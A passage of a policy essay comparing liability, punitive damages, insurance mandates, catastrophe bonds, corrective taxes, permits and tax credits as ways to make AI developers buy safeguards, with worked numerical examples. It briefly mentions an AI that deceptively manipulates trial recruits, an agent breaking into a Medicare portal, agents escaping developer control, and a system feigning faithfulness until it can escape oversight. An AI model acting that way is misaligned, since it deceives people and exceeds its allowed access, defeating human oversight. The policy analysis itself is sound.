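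**Changing behaviour.** The threat of being sued may not deter a company that expects a large prize for finishing first, though one case suggests that legal pressure can influence frontier developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a legal filing by Florida, and promised not to resume until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the filing caused the pause. Florida was also asking a judge to restrict new models, so the pause is weak evidence about whether the threat of damages changes behaviour.

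Liability could also deter developers from releasing systems that would do more good than harm. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI calls the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, and replies that developers would only be paying for harm they cause. Weil adds that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, developers and customers should be willing to cover the cost. This reply works when the developer can charge for most of the benefits. Suppose instead that a model brings $3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer can collect only $500 million because most of the benefits go to people who learn from its published research. Society would gain $2 billion, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $500 million by releasing the model.

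### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposed fix is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Punitive damages are a sum paid on top of the victim's compensation, usually to punish and deter especially bad conduct. Weil would award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of much worse harm, too large to insure.

His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to recruit people honestly, manipulates them into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, so the case shows that its makers did not control it. The court would add damages for the catastrophe that a similar failure could have caused.

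This works better the more near misses there are for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. In the safeguard example, suppose there are ten near misses per catastrophe and the safeguard cuts the probability of a near miss from 10% to 5%. Punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would then give the company another $450 million in expected savings from the safeguard. Added to the $50 million it already saved, this matches the full benefit to society. Damages above $3 billion per near miss would be enough to make it buy the safeguard. But if near misses were only as common as catastrophes, even taking all of the company's $10 billion would raise its total expected savings to just $100 million, and it still wouldn't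 buy the safeguard.

The calculation assumes that the safeguard reduces near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion, which may be false in the cases that matter most. Weil notes that a more strategic system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer that trained away every small, visible deception could avoid punitive damages without reducing this danger. If warning shots are rare, Weil thinks governments may have to fall back on approving models before release.

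Courts would also have to set damages for harm that did not happen. In the Hugging Face case, one expert might put the chance of a far worse outcome at one in a thousand, and another at one in a million. The damages would differ by a factor of a thousand, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. If a near miss did $1 million of damage, nine times that would be $9 million, far below the $3 billion in the example. A legislature could perhaps create a civil penalty for dangerous near misses instead, but its size would also invite a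 constitutional challenge.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes keeping ordinary damages but adding *shared residual liability*. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay the full damages, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Similarly, when an insurer fails, American states already make other insurers contribute to its unpaid claims. Friedman hopes the scheme would lead competitors to monitor one another.

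Suppose five companies have $10 billion each, and an accident at any one makes each liable for up to that amount. The safeguard now saves the industry 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, which is more than its price. But the company that must buy it still saves only $50 million. Its four rivals save the other $200 million, so the scheme works only if they pay for part of the safeguard or press the company to buy it.

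Both sides could gain from such a bargain, but the rivals would first need to know that the safeguard was missing, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could also prevent the bargain. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit alleging that the companies broke that law by coordinating a slowdown. A statute that required rivals to police each other would need to specify which agreements they could make.

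How each company's share is set could also weaken the scheme. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI products, as the US agency that insures bank deposits uses formulas to set banks' contributions. Two companies of equal size would then pay equal shares even if only one had bought the safeguard. The $100 billion accident would also bankrupt all five companies, including any that had been careful. A cap on contributions would prevent this but bring back some of the uncovered loss that the scheme is meant to remove.

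### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Because harm can be difficult to trace, the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

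The directive is much narrower than strict liability for frontier development. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. A company whose servers an AI agent had wiped would have to sue under another law, as would a government agency in the position of Services Australia. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

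The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but abandoned it in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and link a company's fault to what its AI did. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the hacking incidents have renewed calls for such a law and raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product exists.

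### American bills and lawsuits

Several proposals in the United States would cover harm to outsiders more directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan to make it easier for bystanders to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, the provision closely fits the Medicare breach, since OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into the portal.

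One complaint about the clause is that it would end the release of open weights. Since nobody can recall published copies, a developer could face claims for years over systems it no longer controls. That exposure depends largely on who is liable for a modified model. The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as its developer, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability has a similar concept of "substantial alteration". Such a rule would protect the original developer when someone else removes the safeguards, but not when an unmodified copy causes harm.

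Supporters could answer that if nobody can control a dangerous model after release, its developer ought to hesitate to release it. This is a good answer for models that could help cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one for ordinary open models, whose developers give away most of the benefits but would have to pay for all of the harm.

Plaintiffs are already suing AI companies under existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Governments have brought the largest suits of 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, eight states followed in October, and California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack.

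California argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state says the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

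How much OpenAI could have to pay is hard to judge, partly because it depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with restitution and the profits from the alleged violations. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If the court counted 80 violations, the total penalty would be $400,000, less than the company was spending each day to search its records. The penalty could be enormous if the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement.

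### An order to stop

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Unlike damages, an injunction does not let the company continue the activity by paying for the harm. It can prevent harm too large for any company to pay for, but the judge must decide how dangerous the activity is before the harm happens.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an unusually broad injunction. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and bar AI systems from autonomously conducting research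 into such systems.

The plaintiffs must show an injury of their own, because California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. According to Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they argue that they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. They also rely on the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's remark about insurers is especially useful to them, since courts traditionally grant injunctions when money would be an inadequate remedy.

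The earlier example can show when a court would be justified in halting a project. Suppose the model is worth $5 billion to society. If it has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, releasing it with the safeguard leaves a net gain of $4.3 billion, so the court should order the safeguard and let the project continue. If the chance is 10% and the safeguard cuts it to 5%, the expected harm with the safeguard is $5 billion. The safeguard costs another $200 million, so society does better to stop the project. Damages would not reliably stop it, because a company with $10 billion in assets would expect to pay only $500 million in damages with the safeguard, or $1 billion without it.

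A judge would therefore have to decide whether the risk was nearer 1% or 10%, and the plaintiffs' quotations offer little help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, but that estimate covers the whole technology. A judge could not infer from it how much the danger would fall if five American groups stopped while developers elsewhere continued. California's request is easier to assess because a court could order OpenAI to isolate and monitor its test systems without forecasting the future of AI.

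The broad order also raises a question of legitimacy. The court has authority to apply the statute, must give reasons, and answers to higher courts. But California's legislators banned unfair business practices in general terms and did not decide whether frontier AI development should continue. The plaintiffs can reply that companies should not settle the question by default while legislatures delay, and that lawmakers could still replace the court's order with their own rule.

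## Insurance for catastrophic AI accidents

The company that turned down a $200 million safeguard had only $10 billion to lose in a $100 billion accident. Insurance can put more money at stake. An insurer agrees to pay claims up to a limit in return for a yearly premium, so it has its own reason to prevent an accident. Weil and Arnold doubt that this would work without liability. A developer that owes its victims nothing has little reason to buy insurance, and its insurer would have no claims to pay.

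### How insurers make their customers safer, or less safe

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every accident it prevents. It can inspect customers, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, and charge riskier customers more or refuse to cover them. Some insurers also pay for safety research. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and how car insurers later funded crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers the whole street has a financial reason to count that benefit, while the house's owner does not.

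Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance against AI risks. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it, but the policies he recommends could bring his employer business. Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that they hope insurance can reduce the risks of AI as it reduced the risk of fire in Philadelphia.

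Insurance can also make customers less careful because someone else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Moreover, a liability insurer loses money when its customer owes damages, not whenever somebody gets hurt, so hiring good lawyers may reduce claims more cheaply than hiring good engineers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers bring in lawyers soon after an attack to shield information from later lawsuits. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so the insurer may never learn which ones work. Trout accepts this criticism and proposes strict liability, under which a company gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

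### Trout's test

Insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a two-step test. The first step is to look for existing pressures toward too little care that an insurer could correct. If there are none, insurance can only add moral hazard. If there are some, the second step is to ask whether insurers would have the means and the motive to correct them.

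Trout finds that insurers can add little for accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, because those customers can leave. He finds that insurers can add much more for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. One reason is that, as in the example of the two companies and the costly test, a careful developer can lose sales, and one company's disaster hurts its rivals too. Another is that young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced.

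Trout places judgment-proofness, the problem in the safeguard example, surprisingly low on his list. He concludes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion in damages but that many start-ups could not. He chose that figure because it is about the most cover that any company can buy. This is reasonable for judging what insurers can do, but it doesn't address damages above $20 billion that companies could not pay.

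On the second step, Trout argues that insurers make the most effort when they have a few large customers, when one claim could ruin them, and when they specialise in a single industry. They also try harder when competing insurers can't profit from their safety work. The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent leaks sometimes led to more pollution, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have reduced the harm.

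### How much cover would pay for the safeguard

Suppose the law now requires the company to carry $50 billion of insurance. The safeguard still cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| | Premium without safeguard | Premium with safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium follows the risk | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
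| Flat premium | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |

If the premium follows the risk, the safeguard saves the company more than its $200 million cost, so the company buys it. If the premium is flat, the company gains only the $50 million it saves by protecting its own assets, which the accident would wipe out despite the insurance. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it. Flat-premium cover can even be worse than no cover. If the accident cost only $50 billion, the insurer would pay for all of it, and the company would lose even the $50 million incentive to be careful.

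No insurer sells $50 billion of cover, however. With $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the company $100 million in premiums and $50 million in expected losses of its own, less than the $200 million it costs. The safeguard pays for itself only if cover exceeds $30 billion. An insurer could require the safeguard as a condition of cover, but at $20 billion it would be asking a customer to spend $200 million to save the insurer $100 million in expected claims, and a competitor could offer easier terms. A real insurer would add a margin for uncertainty to the premium, but this would strengthen the incentive to buy the safeguard only if buying it also reduced the margin.

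An insurer has more reason to fund a safeguard if it is research that every developer can use. Suppose one insurer covers five developers for $10 billion each, and each has the same chance of an accident. If research costing $200 million cuts expected claims by $50 million per developer, the insurer saves $250 million in claims and would gain by paying the full cost itself. Under Friedman's plan for shared liability, rivals would have to bargain over who paid. The best argument for having only one insurer is that it avoids this bargaining.

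### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Most of the insurance market has been moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest account. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes licensed private verification of AI systems, which the report recommends. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions that year. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the company that drafts the standard wording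 confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

CSIS calls insurers' refusal to cover AI risks "regulation by withdrawal." Refusing cover can be a powerful sanction, but a blanket exclusion doesn't reward companies for taking precautions, because it applies to careful and careless companies alike.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because ordinary policies exclude events such as radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Specialist AI insurers cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, though OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In the example, the premium on $300 million of cover would fall by only $1.5 million if the company bought the safeguard.

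Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance scholars quoted by CSIS, think worries about uninsurable AI are exaggerated. Existing policies are paying some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market to grow, as one did for hacking. They may well be right about everyday losses. But it is much harder to imagine coverage growing from $50 million policies to the tens of billions in the example without government help.

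### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Trout therefore wants a law that makes developers buy cover, but he thinks the obvious version would achieve little. He contrasts two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
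| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for dangers such as mass-casualty weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Who may provide cover | Almost anyone, including the company's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with strong finances |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, set rough prices and wait for claims to show whether those prices were right. That is sensible for small losses, but an insurer can't wait for several catastrophes to learn how to price them. With billions at stake on a handful of customers, it would have to study the risk in advance.

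The ban on subsidiaries matters because large companies often insure themselves through a *pure captive*, an insurer they own that covers only them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive can set money aside, but it leaves the parent's money at risk and brings in no outsider who could challenge overconfident managers. It also has no reason to pay for research that helps the parent's rivals.

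Few independent insurers would want to cover catastrophic AI accidents. The insurers Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, and he expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a *mutual*, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If developers refuse, governments could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

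A mutual would have access to the developers' engineers, but the companies it inspected would also own it. Trout replies that no single company would control the board, and that each would want the others to be careful. This argument is convincing for losses the members share. But with $2 billion of cover against a $100 billion accident, most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the mutual, and its members could all prefer rules that cost them little. Trout also concedes that, under negligence law, a monopoly insurer might resist safety research, because better industry practice would raise the standard that courts expect of every customer. A legislature that wanted such a body to set safety rules would have to give outsiders some power over those rules.

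### Nuclear plants and computer hacking

The nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. In the 1950s, electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and required them to buy insurance, and the government agreed to cover some losses beyond the private policies. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers. Congress later phased out the government's indemnity and relied more on the industry. If losses from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own coverage, all the companies in the industry must contribute.

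The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates as riskier. Trout reports that its ratings agree fairly well with those of the federal regulator and a private safety index. This shows that insurers could recognise a safer plant, but it doesn't show that the surcharge made any plant safer. Serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit, though it is hard to say how much they contributed because a federal agency inspects the same plants.

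Insurance against hacking developed without close inspection of customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to reduce customers' risk. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that did not show how well a customer had set up its defences, and customers and brokers resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company usually could not lower its premium by improving its security.

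Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, arguing that they helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard. Trout adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, a year of two huge attacks, American insurers' losses were about 32% of premiums. This suggests that they charged enough overall, but insurers can profit without making their customers safer.

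Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a few large companies that a specialist could inspect closely. Its advantage over both precedents is that an insurer can hire people to test a model by attacking it before setting a premium, whereas no insurer can test a reactor by causing a meltdown. But developers replace their models within months, while reactors run for decades. A reactor accident also happens in one place, while CSIS warns that one fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of insured businesses at once. Insurers normally survive by covering many risks that are unlikely to go wrong together, but here they would in effect be covering one very large risk.

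### Setting a price without a loss record

Schwarcz and Wolff's most basic objection is that insurers have too few past accidents to calculate a price. Trout answers that this is true of every new technology, and again points to nuclear reactors. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. When regulators reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer.

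This is good evidence that insurers can estimate risk better than official experts, even with very little data, though it may overstate their accuracy. Insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so the frequency implied by their premiums was probably higher than the one they believed.

Pricing the safeguard is harder than pricing the industry. At a yearly chance of 1%, a company would have one accident a century on average, and at 0.5% one every two centuries. An insurer couldn't tell these rates apart from loss records in time to be useful, so it would have to rely on tests, near misses and a theory of how accidents happen. Insurers can also miss a danger entirely. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which many withdrew cover or raised prices steeply. Trout concludes that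 insurers can price only the dangers they have thought about, and he would require them to work through disaster scenarios.

If insurers can't judge individual companies, Trout says, they can still base premiums on size and scale of use. That would discourage developers from running as many risky projects, but it would not reward them for buying safeguards. Insurers could instead require particular precautions as a condition of cover, but they would need to know which precautions work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement about that.

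### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money that insurers lack. They already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, which acts as a premium. Independent assessors score its safety, and a worse score means a higher payment.
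4. If a catastrophe defined in the contract happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for losses. If none happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

Investors put up the money in advance, so victims don't depend on the insurer staying solvent, but the sum might be small. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors want several times that for a risk they barely understand, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the sum raised each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could raise $350 million to $500 million. A safeguard that halved the expected loss would save each of them about $5 million a year. Even if the market grew to $5 billion, which AI Frontiers describes as possible, each would save $50 million to $70 million, well short of $200 million.

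The contract must also define a catastrophe. A bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but could take years. It could pay out when something measurable happens, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to outside computers. This would be quick, but that trigger would have released the money over the Medicare breach, which did almost no damage. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the methods, so that a technical event sets the money aside and a court decides whether to release it.

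### Government indemnity at a price that follows the risk

Only governments could promise to cover losses in the hundreds of billions. CSIS recommends preparing a layered scheme like the one for nuclear accidents, and cites a sketch by AIUC and others in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund the next tens of billions, and the government the rest. If the government charged nothing for the top layer, it would be subsidising the largest risks.

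A fee that ignores safety would not help either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the old fees for nuclear indemnity depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. He proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and on how dangerous experts think the run would be. If the fee equalled the full expected harm, buying the safeguard would lower it from $1 billion to $500 million for the company in the example. That $500 million saving equals the safeguard's benefit to society, and no private policy in the example could match it.

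The government would set the fee by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers. Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout would leave out a company's own answers when calculating its fee. He would also pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people then earn most by saying what they think, provided they expect most others to be honest too.

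However, the method rewards honesty, and honest experts can all make the same mistake. The survey would also have to ask about each company's safeguards, because asking only about computing power would produce another fee that doesn't depend on how careful a company is. For the very worst accidents, the indemnity would be worthless, since no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout accepts this and defends the fee because it would influence developers before an accident, which makes it a tax on dangerous training runs.

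## Taxes, subsidies, permits and public purchasing

A *corrective tax* charges a company for the harm its activity does to other people. An example is a fee that rises with the danger of a training run. Such a tax is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who introduced the idea in 1920. Governments can pay a *subsidy* for activities that benefit others. A *tradable permit* allows its holder a fixed amount of an activity; the government limits the total, and holders can sell permits to each other. A *procurement condition* is a requirement a supplier must meet before the government will buy from it.

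| Tool | What officials have to measure |
|---|---|
| Corrective tax | How much of the activity each company does, and the harm from a little more of it |
| Subsidy | How much useful work a company does, and how much it would have done anyway |
| Tradable permit | How much of the activity each company does, and what total is acceptable |
| Procurement condition | Whether the supplier meets the condition |

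### A tax equal to the harm

Let *D*(*q*) be the expected harm to outsiders from *q* units of an activity. The efficient tax per unit is the marginal external harm,

*t* = *D*′(*q*),

measured at the level of *q* that is best for society. A company that pays it will stop at the point where one more unit would do more harm than it earns.

In the safeguard example, spending $200 million would halve an expected harm of $1 billion, of which the company already bears $100 million under strict liability. The tax should therefore be $900 million without the safeguard and $450 million with it. Buying the safeguard would then save the company $450 million in tax and $50 million in expected liability, for a total of $500 million, the same as the benefit to society.

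A tax office, like an insurer, could not tell a 1% chance of an accident from a 0.5% chance, so it would have to tax something it can count, such as computing power. Suppose the tax is 90% and the training run uses $1 billion worth of computing. The company owes $900 million on the run with or without the safeguard, so spending $200 million on the safeguard again saves it only $50 million. If half the cost of the safeguard is computing for extra tests, the tax adds $90 million to its price. Lawmakers could exempt testing, but companies would then have a reason to describe training as testing. The tax would still discourage large runs, though computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

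Revenue is also easy to count, but a tax on it would miss agents that are not for sale, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. A tax on use, for instance on each *token* (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), comes closer to measuring how much contact a model has with the world, but it would tax poetry and hacking at the same rate.

Charging developers for the damage their models actually cause can fail even when they are able to pay, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. If society expects a model to do $5 billion of harm but its developer honestly expects $1 billion, the developer will release it if it stands to make a $3 billion profit. A tax charged in advance can correct the final release decision, but in the paper's economic model it may also lead developers to experiment on the public too much. The regulator can't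 work out the right tax without knowing what developers privately believe. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer staged approval to a tax.

### When a cap is safer than a tax

A regulator that can't measure harm well usually can't measure the value of AI to companies either. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* compares taxes with caps for a regulator that is unsure what its rules will cost. A tax fixes the price of an activity and leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the opposite.

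Suppose a regulator thinks that the most valuable training run of the year is worth $1.2 billion to its developer, and that each further run is worth $100 million less than the one before. The eighth is worth $500 million and the ninth $400 million. The first eight runs each do $100 million of expected harm to outsiders, but each run after that does $2 billion, perhaps because defenders can no longer keep up. The regulator therefore wants eight runs, and can either issue eight tradable permits or charge a tax of $450 million per run.

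Now suppose every run is worth $400 million more than the regulator thought. Under the tax, companies go ahead with twelve runs. The four extra runs are worth $2.6 billion to the companies but do $8 billion of harm, so society loses $5.4 billion. Under the permits, companies still go ahead with eight runs, which remains the right number.

The tax does better than the cap if each run does $450 million of harm, however many runs there are. The best number of runs is then twelve, which is the number the tax produces. The cap blocks four of those runs, worth $2.6 billion, to prevent $1.8 billion of harm, a net loss of $800 million. The table also covers the opposite mistake, in which runs are worth $400 million less than the regulator thought.

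| Loss to society | Tax of $450 million | Cap of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm jumps after eight runs; runs worth more than expected | $5.4 billion | None |
| Harm jumps after eight runs; runs worth less than expected | $0.6 billion | None |
| Harm is $450 million per run; runs worth more than expected | None | $0.8 billion |
| Harm is $450 million per run; runs worth less than expected | None | $0.8 billion |

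Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2*C*″²

The regulated quantity is precaution, which in the example means training runs that companies give up. *C*″ is how quickly the cost of giving up another run rises, *B*″ (zero or negative) is how quickly the benefit falls, and *σ*² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the marginal cost. A positive Δ favours the tax. With constant harm, *B*″ is zero, *C*″ is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.4 (in billions of dollars), so Δ is 0.8, as in the table. The formula assumes smooth curves, so it does not cover a sudden jump exactly, but Weitzman advises against trying to "fool around" with prices for near-jumps.

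Harm from AI-enabled fraud or bad advice probably grows roughly in line with use, which favours a tax. Harm from a model that can help someone start a pandemic looks more like a sudden jump, which favours a cap. Weitzman also showed that the case for a cap is stronger when the cost and benefit of restraint rise together. This seems likely for frontier models, since the capabilities that make a training run unexpectedly profitable could also make it unexpectedly dangerous. Taxes work best with many independent producers, because a single price shifts activity to whoever can do it most cheaply, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they use similar methods.

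All of this favours a cap on the most dangerous training, but only if the regulator knows roughly where the danger starts. A cap of eight training runs gives no protection if harm jumps after the fifth. A regulator can also combine the two tools. Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a well-chosen combination must do at least as well as either alone.

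Tradable permits raise another problem. Trading sends permits to the companies that will pay most for them, which is efficient if one company's training is as dangerous as another's. But if the permits are for units of computing power, one company could buy them all and train a single, much larger model. Total computing power would stay the same, but the largest model would be far more capable. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly concludes that, for pollution, fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A permit scheme for AI would need a limit on each model as well as on the total. No government had adopted one by late 2026.

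### Taxes in force and taxes proposed

American tax law currently encourages AI development. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists state sales-tax exemptions and property-tax reductions for data centres, and federal rules that let companies write off equipment quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. A corrective tax on computing would first have to offset whatever discount these rules give.

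None of Ramzanali's 34 headings covers a charge based on a developer's accident risk. Most of the proposals are meant to raise money or protect workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, and raise the rates as unemployment rose. A company could reduce this tax by selling less, but making its products safer would not reduce it. The bill was still a proposal in September 2026.

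ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) objects that automation has never led to a lasting fall in the demand for workers, and that slowing AI down is the wrong response to job losses. Even if that is right, it has little bearing on accidents. A tax meant to raise revenue should change behaviour as little as possible. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore want to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses invest in to produce other things. A corrective tax, by contrast, is meant to change behaviour, and would have to cover dangerous training whether it was for consumers or businesses.

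### Tax credits for safety research

Subsidies are politically easier. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a publicly available safety framework.

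In the safeguard example, a 25% credit is worth $50 million if the safeguard counts as research. With the $50 million the company already saves, that covers half the price, so the credit would have to be 75% to cover the rest. The credit might also be worth nothing to some companies. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for such companies. But Haykel's illustration turns $40 million of research into $10 million of tax-exempt income, which at the federal rate of 21% would save a profitable company $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save it the full $10 million.

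A company could also collect the money without becoming any safer. Under the rule about rising spending, a company that spent a steady $40 million a year would get nothing after the first year, while one that alternated between $10 million and $70 million would spend the same total and collect $17.5 million every second year. Relabelling ordinary product design would be even easier, since the eight eligible fields include "human-AI collaboration", which could describe a good deal of it.

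In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme with a research credit, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Taking benefits back is the most promising part because it makes the reward depend on what happens later. But, as with lawsuits, somebody has to discover the harm. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, adds that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, and that companies might move abroad to escape penalties.

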